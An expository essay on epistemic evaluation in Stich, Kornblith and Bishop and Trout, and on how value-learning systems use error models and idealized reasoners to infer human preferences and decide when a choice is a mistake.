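Suppose that thinking well of everybody leaves a woman 20 units a year better off than being accurate about them would. After four years she becomes the treasurer of a charity, and the same habit now leaves her 50 units a year worse off. If she notices after a year and stops, she ends up 30 units ahead. But if she also thinks well of the people stealing from the charity, she may never notice, and ten years after taking up the habit she would be 220 units behind.

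This is a better argument than the one about toasters. Her habit causes mistakes, which she could weigh against its benefits, but it also stops her from finding out when the mistakes have become too harmful. Stich could reply that his procedure includes this harm as well, and it does, but she has to foresee it before she adopts the habit, while her judgment is still good.

However, she doesn't need to be accurate about everything to protect herself. She could stay accurate about how her own life is going, or let an auditor look at the books. Sometimes someone else does the whole evaluation. If doctors want to know whether hopeful patients recover faster than realistic ones, they need accurate records, but the patients' hopes don't have to be accurate. So someone has to keep track of the truth about results, but it need not be the person whose reasoning is being judged.

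### What makes an evaluation epistemic

One of Kornblith's two other complaints about Stich's procedure is that it takes too many things into account. If a friend tells me that a belief of mine is unjustified, that counts against the belief, but other things might count in its favor. Suppose I could bring about world peace by believing something on terrible evidence. Kornblith thinks I should believe it, and he thinks it natural to say that I would be reasoning badly for an excellent cause. On Stich's view I would be reasoning well, because his evaluation already counts everything I value, including peace. Kornblith says this makes the natural description contradict itself. We judge whether a belief is beautiful or morally decent by a limited set of concerns, and he sees no reason why judging it as a piece of reasoning should be different.

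Kornblith also objects that nothing makes Stich's evaluation of beliefs *epistemic*, that is, concerned specifically with knowledge and good thinking. Being about beliefs is not enough, since one could also evaluate beliefs for their elegance. Stich's main examples of what people value are health, happiness and the welfare of their children, which have no special connection with knowledge. Kornblith concludes that Stich has proposed to do without epistemic evaluation rather than given a new account of it.

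Stich would probably accept that description. Bishop and Trout quote him saying that pragmatists recognize no special values for thinking: "There are just values." He also loses less than Kornblith suggests. A doctor who follows Stich can still tell a colleague that a patient's optimism has little evidence behind it and is doing him good. She only has to say "unlikely to be true" where Kornblith would say "epistemically bad." She gives up the assumption that pointing out how little evidence there is amounts to criticizing the patient.

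### Reliable reasoning about things that matter

Other philosophers have tried to keep a separate standard for good reasoning while making it more practical. Bishop and Trout (2008), in *Strategic Reliabilism*, rate a reasoning strategy by how reliable it is, how much effort it takes, and whether it deals with questions that matter to the person using it. Its reliability is the share of its judgments that would be true on the problems its user can expect to face. A strategy should also be *robust*, meaning it works in many kinds of situations. Color vision, for example, is less reliable under artificial light. We can accept the errors or stop trusting it there, which makes it more reliable but less robust.

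Strategic Reliabilism draws on research in which very simple rules do better than experts. Goldberg, in *Man versus Model of Man*, studied 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones by their scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, he built a formula that imitated that psychologist's judgments, and the formulas were generally more accurate than the psychologists. One likely reason is that a formula treats the same scores the same way every time, while a person gets tired or changes his mind. An even simpler rule, which Bishop and Trout call the Goldberg Rule, adds three of a patient's scores, subtracts two others, and gives a diagnosis of psychosis if the result is 45 or more. It was right about 70 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best psychologist. Strategic Reliabilism recommends the rule because it is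 more accurate, takes less than a minute, and addresses an important problem.

Bishop and Trout give similar advice about planning. People usually estimate how long a job will take by imagining its steps and adding up the times, and they usually guess too low. The Sydney Opera House took ten years longer than its planners expected. Bishop and Trout suggest starting from how long similar jobs have taken. If a philosopher's last five articles took 7, 8, 9, 9 and 12 months, she should start from the average of 9 and be wary of promising the next one in six, even if she can't think of anything that will delay it.

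A strategy that is reliable only about unimportant things does badly on this theory. Bishop and Trout imagine a man who reasons impeccably about the distance between his shoelaces while he falls down stairs and forgets to eat. But importance affects only which questions a person should work on. Once she has taken up a question, she should, on this theory, be as reliable as her resources allow, and the comfort she would get from an answer doesn't count in its favor.

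Bishop and Trout support their theory with what they call the Aristotelian Principle, that people who reason better tend to get better results in the long run. In a review of their book *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Stich (2006) asked why they did not simply judge reasoning by its results. He cited research on men with HIV, who he said lived longer and better if they were unrealistically optimistic. If results are what matter, he argued, then on some subjects "good reasoning will be robustly unreliable." The evidence about these men is less clear than he suggested, but one good example would be enough for his point.

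Bishop and Trout reply that the principle is only a generalization about how the world happens to be. Good reasoning usually leads to better outcomes, and when it doesn't, a person may have a moral or practical reason to reason badly. Kornblith takes the same position on world peace. Bishop and Trout also argue, on pragmatic grounds, that people value such different things that it is hard to say anything general about which strategies are useful, and much easier to say which are reliable. A teacher with 30 students cannot work out what each will want from life, but she can teach them all to read a medical test correctly, and most will be better off for it.

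That is a good reason for the teacher to aim at reliability, but it relies on Stich's standard because it recommends Strategic Reliabilism for its results. A pragmatist could accept Strategic Reliabilism as advice for teachers, much as someone who cares only about saving lives can accept a speed limit. He would still make exceptions when he knew enough about one person to do better, as a doctor may after treating the same patient for 20 years.

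### Whether people can choose the useful belief

Bishop also defends truth by suggesting that we cannot help valuing it. In a 2009 collection on Stich, he compared truth to the prodigal son, whose father embraces him despite knowing that another child deserves it more. He thought that something like Strategic Reliabilism could allow for this by putting truth at its center while still permitting false beliefs when they would help us.

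Stich could not tell exactly what Bishop thought people were unable to do. If Bishop meant that philosophers can't recommend a strategy they believe will yield fewer truths, Stich's answer was that he does so himself without difficulty. He thought Bishop more probably meant that ordinary people can't adopt a strategy that leads them to beliefs they take to be false, and that nobody should advise them to. Stich knew of no studies supporting this, and he thought the relevant question was what people would do once they had accepted his account of truth.

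The claim about ordinary people is almost trivial if taken literally, because anyone who takes a belief to be false has already stopped believing it. A pragmatist only asks people to follow a strategy that they know will produce some false beliefs, without knowing which ones, as Rosa does when she is hopeful. People do this all the time. A psychologist who uses the Goldberg Rule, for example, expects about 30 of every 100 diagnoses to be wrong. But she accepts those errors because she has no more accurate method, whereas Stich would sometimes ask her to accept more errors than she needs to.

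Some people set the bedroom clock ten minutes fast to avoid being late for work. They knowingly choose a misleading clock because it is useful, so the attraction to truth does not stop them. But many of them soon learn to subtract the ten minutes, and then the clock no longer helps. This suggests that Bishop may be right about errors that people can easily spot and correct. If the clock ran fast by a different amount each day, subtracting would be harder and the trick might keep working.

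Helena Matute's experiments support Bishop too, since explicit feedback was enough to end the illusion of control. But the participants had nothing to gain by keeping the illusion, so the experiments don't show what they would have done with one that was helping them. A better test would offer people a choice between two sources of information, such as an accurate step counter and one that overcounts but gets its users to walk more. The experimenters would explain the difference beforehand and check a month later whether those who chose the inaccurate counter still believed its figures. To satisfy Stich, they would also have to persuade some of the participants of his theory of truth, which would be much harder.

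The argument that Bishop makes with Trout assumes less than this. It requires only that people and institutions already judge beliefs by how likely they are to be true, and that it would be very difficult to replace this practice with a purely pragmatic one. They present this as an empirical hypothesis, and it is more plausible for institutions than for individuals. A laboratory that reported whichever results its staff found most useful would soon lose its readers, because they read its reports to find out what happened. A man who overrates his own singing doesn't face the same pressure to be accurate, because nobody relies on him for that information.

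## How a value learner decides that a choice was a mistake

To judge someone's reasoning by Stich's procedure, we need to know what that person wants, but a value learner has to infer this from the person's choices. If a woman spends $50 a month on lottery tickets, she may enjoy the draw, or she may want money and overestimate her chances. A system that accepts the first explanation has a reason to buy her more tickets, and one that accepts the second has a reason to tell her the odds.

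The learner starts with an idealized reasoner, who is free of certain faults, and an error model, which is an assumption about how real choices differ from that reasoner's. It then works out which values would make the person's choices likely if the error model were correct, and acts on those values even where they conflict with what the person chose. Computer scientists call this method inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists had developed nearly the same method more than a decade earlier.

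### The noisy-choice formula

The most common error model assumes that people usually choose the better option but sometimes slip, and that they slip less often when the difference in value is large. In symbols:

P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / Σ exp(β × V(b))

P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a, and V(a) is its value to her. The expression exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Σ stands for the sum over every option b she could choose, including a, so the probabilities of all her options add up to 1. β measures how closely her choices follow her values. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β increases, she comes closer to always choosing the best option.

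Suppose a woman values either tea or coffee 1 unit more than the other, and a learner starts by thinking that each is equally likely to be her favorite. With β = 1, she will choose her favorite about 73 percent of the time. After seeing her choose tea once, the learner should be 73 percent sure that she prefers it, and after three such choices it should be 95 percent sure. If she then chooses coffee, the learner should still be 88 percent sure that she prefers tea, so it will make her tea next time and treat the coffee as a mistake.

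Economists use the same formula but usually explain it differently. According to Rawat and Rust, economists assume that the woman always chooses what is best for her and seems unpredictable only because researchers cannot see everything that affects her choice. She may have slept badly and needed the coffee, for example. Both explanations lead to the same probabilities, so even if the formula fits her behavior perfectly, we cannot tell from it whether she ever made a mistake.

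### Two explanations of a slice of cake

Some mistakes are systematic. Suppose eating a slice of cake gives a man a benefit of 10 now but does 12 worth of harm to his health later, while going without is worth 0. If he gives later harm half weight when he chooses, the cake scores 10 − 6 = 4, so he eats it. At full weight it scores 10 − 12 = −2, so he would be better off without it.

A learner observes only that he eats the cake. The table compares two learners that are both given how much he enjoys it but make different assumptions about how he treats later harms.

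| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed weight on later costs when he chooses | Full | Half |
| Inferred cost to him of the harm to his health | 6 | 12 |
| Score of the cake when he chooses | 4 | 4 |
| Predicted chance that he eats it, with β = 1 | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Value of the cake to him, with costs at full weight | 4 | −2 |
| What the learner should do | Offer him cake | Help him avoid it |

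When a man eats a slice of cake, Learner A infers that he wants cake, and Learner B infers that he wants someone to stop him. Both learners give his choice the same probability, so it isn't evidence for one explanation over the other. Watching him eat a thousand slices in the same circumstances wouldn't help, because both learners would predict each slice equally well.

We can decide what to do without knowing which explanation is right. If B is right, each slice we offer leaves him worse off by 2, and if A is right, each slice we withhold leaves him worse off by 4. We should therefore withhold the cake only if we are more than two-thirds sure that B is right, and we would need to be surer still if he also disliked interference. But this calculation needs a probability for each explanation, which we cannot infer from his eating the cake.

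A learner that allowed only for random slips would have more trouble reaching B's conclusion. With β = 1, a man for whom the cake scored −2 would eat it about 12 percent of the time. One such slip is plausible, but the chance of five in a row is about 1 in 42,000, so the learner would soon infer that he likes the cake. A learner using the noisy-choice formula can therefore treat an occasional mistake as a slip, but it will interpret a habitual mistake as a preference.

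### Inferring biases and preferences together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) was an early attempt to deal with habitual mistakes. Its learner evaluated many combinations of preferences, beliefs, biases and amounts of random noise by how well each explained what a person did, without assuming in advance how the person's choices go wrong.

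The main bias they studied was hyperbolic discounting, in which people care much less about anything that is not immediate. They multiplied the value of something d days away by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures the strength of the bias. With k = 1, a consequence one day away counts half as much as an immediate one, as it does for the cake eater. A person with this bias may prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days.

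This suggests that we could tell the two cake learners apart by having the man order his dessert a week in advance. If the harm comes a day after the cake, he would value the cake at 10/8 = 1.25 and the harm at 12/9 = 1.33. He would refuse the cake about 52 percent of the time if B's explanation is right, but less than 2 percent if A's is. A single refusal would therefore multiply the odds in favor of B by about 29.

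However, if he refuses the cake a week ahead and eats it on the day, we learn that he is inconsistent but not which choice was the mistake. B assumes that he sees his interests more clearly from a distance. His choices also fit the explanation that people planning a meal a week ahead forget how much pleasure food gives them, which would make his choice at the table the better guide.

Evans and colleagues tested their learner on maps on which a person walks to a restaurant. One character, Alice, sets out toward a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and goes in. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut shop. After seeing evidence that the walker preferred the café, 120 people rated explanations of these walks. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. Other people, who knew nothing about the walker, wrote their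 own explanations and more often mentioned false beliefs or ordinary preferences. For example, Alice might not have known that a closer donut shop was open.

In the last experiment, a walker went to the donut shop twice and the café once. A learner whose error model left out the bias inferred that the walker preferred donuts and treated the café visit as noise. The learner that included the bias gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, and 54 percent of 50 human participants agreed. Evans and colleagues count this as a success, but the margin of error on the human figure was 7 points, so people may have been evenly divided. The walker was also imaginary, so the experiment shows only that the learner interprets behavior roughly as people do, and people may misjudge each other's preferences.

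### What happens when the error model is wrong

A value learner is hard to check against real people, because nobody has a list of their true values to compare with its answers. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore simulated people whose values they had chosen. They generated 20 random decision problems, each with 64 possible sets of values, and simulated eight kinds of imperfect decision-making in them. Some of the simulated people were short-sighted, for example, and others were too optimistic or thought they had more control over events than they did.

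A learner that wrongly assumed the noisy-choice formula did very badly, sometimes worse than if it had ignored the evidence and kept its initial guesses. One example shows how this can happen. A short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because he never considers a larger one farther away. The learner assumes that he considered both, and becomes confident that the larger reward is worth little to him. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias did much better than the noisy-choice learner, even when it was wrong about how strong the bias was.

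Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can be easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one if the learner knows about the bias. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever they wanted. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. We can calculate from the paper's log-loss scores that the learner typically gave the true preferences a probability of about 50 percent for the short-sighted drivers and about 25 percent for the far-sighted ones. With four possibilities, 25 percent is no better than guessing.

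A learner can be right to assume random slips but wrong about how common they are. Suppose a woman either likes cake by 2 units or dislikes it by 2, and her true β is 0.5. If she dislikes it, she will still eat it 27 percent of the time. After seeing her eat one slice, a learner that uses the correct β will assign a 73 percent probability to her liking cake. One that assumes β = 3 will assign 99.8 percent, and one that assumes β = 0.1 will assign only 55 percent. A learner that assumes too low a β needs more evidence, while one that assumes too high a β could act on a single slip.

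Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same asymmetry in simulations and recommended erring toward a low β. They also estimated β from how well someone pursued a known goal. In simulations, this helped when the bias was short-sightedness, although often much less than knowing the exact bias, but not when it was optimism. In a study of seven people, estimating β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls. It made little difference when people only had to say which of two routes was better, because they rarely got it wrong.

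No error model of a real person will be perfect, so we need to know how much small inaccuracies matter. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a tiny inaccuracy can lead to a very large error about someone's values. But the proof relies on an imaginary person whose behavior departs from the model at exactly the actions the learner observes. The paper also proves that if choices respond to values in a sufficiently regular way, the average squared error in the inferred values is at most a constant times the inaccuracy of the error model, so halving the inaccuracy halves this upper limit.

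The researchers tested this with ten people who tried to land a spacecraft in a computer game. The learner had to infer where the landing pad was from how they flew. People tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed skilled piloting would infer the wrong location. The learner's estimates improved as the researchers made its error model closer to how people actually flew.

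The encouraging result is less useful to the cake learners than it may seem, because it depends on comparing the person's behavior with what the error model predicts for someone with that person's true values. Hong and colleagues could make this comparison because they knew where the landing pad was. Suppose B is right about the man. If we gave Learner A the true harm of 12, it would predict that he eats the cake only 12 percent of the time, and we would see at once that its error model was wrong. Without that information, Learner A infers a harm of 6 and predicts his behavior very well, so the mistake in its error model doesn't show.

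### Why behavior and simplicity are not enough

A learner that assumes nothing about people's values or errors cannot work them out from behavior alone, however much data it has. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a set of values and a "planner," which turns values into actions and includes all the person's biases. For any behavior and any set of values, some planner turns those values into that behavior. The easiest such planner to describe produces the behavior regardless of the values. So even knowing what the person would do in every situation would not rule out any values.

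Preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists often do, does not help here either. Armstrong and Mindermann give three very simple explanations that fit any behavior. The man may want nothing and eat cake automatically. He may want exactly what he does at every moment and never make a mistake. Or he may want the opposite of everything he does and always choose the worst option. A realistic explanation would probably be longer than any of these, because it would have to include how much he discounts the future, which foods tempt him and how he behaves when he is tired. If we reverse both the values and the planner in the realistic explanation, we also get another that is about as simple and fits equally well.

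The proof about behavior is straightforward, but the claim that realistic explanations are more complex is a conjecture, and how simple an explanation is depends on the language we write it in. Even to reject the absurd idea that people always do the opposite of what they want, an engineer has to assume something about people that their behavior does not show. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*, meaning one about which values are likely or what counts as reasonable behavior. They think people must share many such assumptions, since we often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

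Armstrong and Mindermann also take up Stich's subject. They cite work by Nisbett and his collaborators as evidence that intuitions about rationality differ between cultures, and they describe reflective equilibrium, one proposed way of identifying people's values, as "underdefined and disputed." If they are right, two engineers from different cultures could give their learners the same data but different normative assumptions, and the learners might treat different choices as mistakes.

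### Value learning in 2025 and 2026

Rawat and Rust describe a value learner that inferred what Google Maps users want from a route by analyzing 110 million trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent, and they think it is the largest published application of the method. But they report "relatively little work" on inferring the values of people who reason imperfectly, or on telling whether a poor choice comes from a false belief or from an inability to work out the best option. They conclude that researchers can identify people's values only by making strong assumptions that are hard to check.

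Some recent work tries to replace these assumptions with evidence. For instance, the 2025 paper *Supervised Reward Inference* proposes showing a learner how people behave when their goals are already known, so that it can learn how behavior relates to goals and use this to infer other people's goals. This could correct Learner A if the known cases included people who wanted to avoid cake and ate it anyway. But someone would first have to decide that those people really wanted to avoid it, and the method also assumes that people make similar mistakes when they pursue their own goals.

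Other work limits the damage from a slightly wrong error model. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers people who are slightly mistaken about their goal, or whose choices are more or less random than the learner assumes. It proves that the inferred values lead to results about as good as those people achieve themselves, apart from an error that shrinks with more data. This is reassuring if the people are experts, but if B is right about the cake eater, a learner that did as well for him as he does for himself would keep giving him cake.

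Many people now ask language models for advice that depends on what they want, such as what to cook or whether to take a job. Nobody has to write an error model for this, but the answers still depend on how the language model interprets people's choices. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, compared the predictions of models such as GPT-4o with a large set of real human decisions, and found that the models predicted more rational choices than people made. The models' inferences from other people's choices also correlated highly with the inferences people make. Newer models may predict people better. But the result raises a doubt about Evans and colleagues' test, because a learner can agree with human judges when both overestimate how rational people are.

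A system that overestimates people's rationality will tend to mistake their errors for preferences. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) suggests that language models do something like this, even when the behavior they have read about is no evidence of a preference. In one of its experiments, models were told about people whose preferences among currencies did not match what the currencies were worth. The paper acknowledges that a model could reasonably suppose these people had some unknown reason for their preferences, much as an economist might about the woman's coffee. It also proposes that published studies of human biases may make language models more biased, although those studies clearly describe the behavior as a mistake.

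Researchers can also train language models to infer preferences step by step. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models* (2026) studies models that recommend options to a user over several rounds and learn from what the user picks. One model learned from the user's actual choices, and another from the recommendations of an ideal assistant that updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem. In this task, however, the user always picks the option they like best, so a model could become very good at it without ever having to recognize that a choice was a mistake.

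*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does allow for mistakes, but it studies language models playing games. Estimating the models' preferences and errors together predicted new choices better than assuming they planned perfectly. Better predictions do not guarantee that the inferred preferences are right, since Learners A and B predict the man's eating equally well. But the researchers had told each model which priorities to adopt, so they could check the inferred preferences against those instructions.

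With a human, the nearest substitute is to ask. The man might say he wishes he had not eaten the cake, which seems to support B. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's statements about their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. He might also be saying what he thinks his doctor wants to hear. The learner therefore needs an error model for his statements as well as for his choices.

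## Which idealized reasoner should set the standard

An error model describes how people fall short of an idealized reasoner, so an engineer has to specify that reasoner before a learner can treat any choice as a mistake. A man who regrets eating cake may have fallen short of someone who always chooses consistently, someone who knows more about sugar, or a calmer version of himself, and these three would not always make the same choice.

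### Someone who chooses consistently

Economists usually compare people with someone who maximizes expected utility. Her preferences obey a short list of axioms. Transitivity, for example, requires that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone who obeys the axioms chooses as if she had given every outcome a number and picked the option with the highest average. By this standard, a person has made a mistake somewhere if no set of numbers could explain all her choices.

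The economist Maurice Allais found a pair of choices that lead many people to break the axioms. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a version with large prizes, which we can present as a draw of one ticket from 100.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
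| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Let winning nothing be worth 0, winning $500,000 be worth 1, and winning $2,500,000 be worth v. For someone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, 1 must be more than 0.1v + 0.89, so v is less than 1.1. If she also prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, 0.1v must be more than 0.11, so v is more than 1.1.

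A learner that uses this standard can tell that something is wrong, but as Infante and colleagues point out, the axioms do not show which choice to correct. In their simpler example of the same problem, students who had just received a coffee mug asked for a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose either a mug or money valued the mug at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but neither figure is obviously wrong.

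Someone can also be perfectly consistent and want terrible things. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that expected utility theory does not tell us which preferences are acceptable. They also think the standard can be too strict. A woman might have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may have no overall preference, and this need not be a failure of reasoning. A learning system that has to give each option a number would attribute to her a preference she does not have.

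### Whether people accept correction

The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped develop the theory, at first chose as Allais expected, but then changed his mind and wrote that he had "corrected an error." If most people reacted as Savage did, an engineer could defend consistency as a standard that people apply to themselves.

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested this in 1974. They gave 29 people imaginary choices like Allais's, showed them an argument for the answer they had not given, and let them choose again. Most did not react like Savage, and breaking the axiom remained the most common pattern. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues report in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) that Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse have since confirmed the result with modern methods.

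Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reached a different conclusion. They asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates, whether they wanted a choice made for them according to each of six axioms or would rather choose for themselves. On average, about 85 percent chose the axiom. About 10 percent chose "control" rules that reversed the axioms, such as a rule that gives you C instead of A if you prefer A to B and B to C. The participants then chose among lotteries that often lead people to break the axioms. Those who had adopted an axiom broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

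Finally, the researchers showed participants each case where their lottery choices conflicted with a rule they had adopted. Participants could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing. Any of these decisions could determine their pay.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed lottery choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
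| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All control rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

By the axiom of irrelevant alternatives, a diner who orders fish from a menu of fish, steak and soup should still order fish when the soup runs out. Independence is the axiom that people break in Allais's problem. Stochastic dominance requires them to take a lottery that gives a better chance of reaching some prize levels and no worse a chance of reaching any other. (The remaining people did something else, such as changing their choices in a way that still broke the rule.)

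Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47 percent as choices that people saw as mistakes. But people also changed their choices to fit a control rule in a fifth of conflicts, so some of them may accept almost any correction. This is a bigger problem in the online version, which had 500 participants and concentrated on independence. People changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31 percent of conflicts, and to fit its reverse at the same rate. Those who adopted the reversed rule tended to understand the instructions less well, so the groups are not strictly comparable. Still, the online result gives little reason to think that people changed their choices because they saw the point of the axiom. People with above-average scores on a reasoning test were about as likely to drop the axiom as to change their choices.

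Herweg and colleagues suspected that the absurd control rules had made the real axioms look more attractive. They left the control rules out, tested four axioms on 237 people, and let everyone reconsider all their decisions. They also chose lotteries that give people a reason to break the axioms. In one problem, the computer draws a number that determines what both lotteries pay.

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
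|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20 percent chance of paying €30, but A has a 42 percent chance of paying €9 and B only a 38 percent chance. A is therefore better by the axiom of stochastic dominance, and pays 36 cents more on average. However, someone who chooses A has a 20 percent chance of getting nothing when B would have paid €30. If she chooses B, the most she can miss out on is €21. If avoiding the greater regret is worth more than 36 cents to her, a pragmatist would say she is right to choose B.

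In this study, Herweg and colleagues could clearly classify about a quarter of the patterns of behavior as intentional or mistaken violations. Nearly 70 percent of these were intentional, meaning that people kept breaking the axiom and in the end did not want it to determine their choices. The rest were mistakes, which were about as common as intentional violations for stochastic dominance but less common for the other three axioms, including transitivity.

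Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They find that people see violations as mistakes for only two axioms, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity, and suggest that the others may be too complicated for people to notice when they break them. Since Herweg and colleagues found that most violations of transitivity were intentional, a learner has the best evidence for treating violations of irrelevant alternatives as mistakes. For violations of any other axiom, it would do better to ask the person.

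### Someone with true beliefs

Many choices go wrong because of a false belief rather than an inconsistency. In an example on the forum LessWrong, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but a friend who knows the diamond is in box B can work out that Fred would want box B if he knew where the diamond was. By this standard, a choice is a mistake if the person would have chosen differently with true beliefs.

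An observer can often check a person's belief without first deciding what that person ought to want. Infante and colleagues doubt most claims about mistaken preferences, but even they accept that it may be reasonable to say a customer has made a mistake if complicated tariffs lead her to pay more for the same energy.

We also have to say which true beliefs the idealized reasoner has. If she knows everything, everyone who bought a losing lottery ticket made a mistake, and so did everyone who insured a house that did not burn down. It makes more sense to compare people with someone who knows the odds but not the outcome.

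Even then, correcting one fault can make the effect of another worse. For the sick man, exercise is worthwhile even if it has only a 5 percent chance of slowing his disease. Suppose that this is the true chance, but he is so discouraged that he would not exercise for any chance below 20 percent. He exercises only because he wrongly thinks the chance is 30 percent. If his belief were corrected but he remained just as discouraged, he would stay in bed, so by this standard his decision to exercise is a mistake.

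### The person you would be on reflection

We could avoid this result by imagining the man both well informed and less discouraged. Philosophers who hold ideal-advisor theories do something like this. In one version, what is good for you is what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of you would want for you as you actually are. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a similar goal for an AI system acting for all of humanity. The system would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had developed further together, so long as their wishes converged.

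On this standard, your choice is a mistake if the improved version of you would want you to choose differently. But enough improvement might turn you into someone with different interests. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who is curious about a mathematical question. If learning more would turn the hunter into someone like the scientist, answering the scientist's question would hardly help the hunter. It is better to ask, as an ideal-advisor theorist would, what the scientist would want for the hunter. But someone who no longer cares about becoming chief may be a poor judge of how much it matters to someone who does.

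Joe Carlsmith long treated a view of this kind as a best guess about what makes things valuable, but in *On the limits of idealized values* he criticizes it as circular, indeterminate and passive. It is circular if we need values to decide what counts as an improvement. A man may wish he were more ruthless, for example, and that wish might itself need correcting. It is indeterminate if different kinds of improvement would turn the same person into different ideal selves. A woman who reads the Stoics before the Romantics may end up with different values than if she had read them in the opposite order, although she is equally well informed either way. And someone who keeps asking what her ideal self would choose may be passively waiting for an answer when she needs to decide.

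Carlsmith ends up with a more modest view. He thinks you can be mistaken about how to get what you already value, and that you can decide how much authority to give your imagined selves. The first claim closely resembles Stich's pragmatism. This comparison is an inference, because Carlsmith writes about what we should value and Stich writes about how we should reason.

### Someone who makes good use of limited time

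A resource-rational reasoner has human limits but makes the best use of her time and computing power. On this standard, acting from habit is not bad reasoning if planning would take too long. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend the standard for value learners because it can help predict where people will take shortcuts, so engineers don't have to list every human bias in advance. They also call it "forgiving" because it leaves room for mistakes and gives more weight to choices people have thought about for longer.

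For example, take the woman who prefers either tea or coffee by 1 unit. Suppose β, which measures how closely her choices follow her values, is 0.5 when she is in a hurry and 3 when she has time to think. She will choose her favorite 62 percent of the time in a hurry and 95 percent after thinking. If she chooses tea in a hurry one morning and coffee after some thought the next, the learner should be 92 percent sure she prefers coffee. If the learner ignored how long she had thought, the two choices would cancel out.

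A person can also reason well and still not get what she wants. Suppose a woman would need an evening to compare energy tariffs, her evening is worth $30 to her, and she would save about $20. She is right not to bother. But she would still rather pay less for energy, so a learner that can compare the tariffs in a second should help her switch. The learner should not assume that she reasoned badly just because she would benefit from its help.

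This is similar to Stich's requirement that we criticize people only if they have a feasible alternative. The comparison is again an inference, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues base their proposal on research in psychology. They say only that the proposal *may* avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem that very different values can explain the same behavior, and there is reason to doubt that it does. A man who never compares tariffs may find comparing them exhausting, or he may like his present supplier. Almost any habit can look like a good use of limited resources if we assume that the alternatives take enough effort. The learner needs separate evidence of that effort, such as how long the man spends on similar tasks.

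### Whether there is an idealized reasoner to find

All these standards assume there is some fact about what the person would choose if we removed the right faults. Infante and colleagues doubt this. They criticize economists for treating each person as an "inner rational agent" inside an error-prone psychological shell, and for never explaining how this inner agent reasons.

Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes whichever of two desserts, cake or fruit, is more prominent on a cafeteria counter. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. Infante and colleagues see no reason why these facts must settle which dessert is better overall. If the facts don't settle it, SuperReasoner can take the more prominent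 dessert without breaking any principle of good reasoning. Joe's choices would then not be mistakes, even though they depend on the display.

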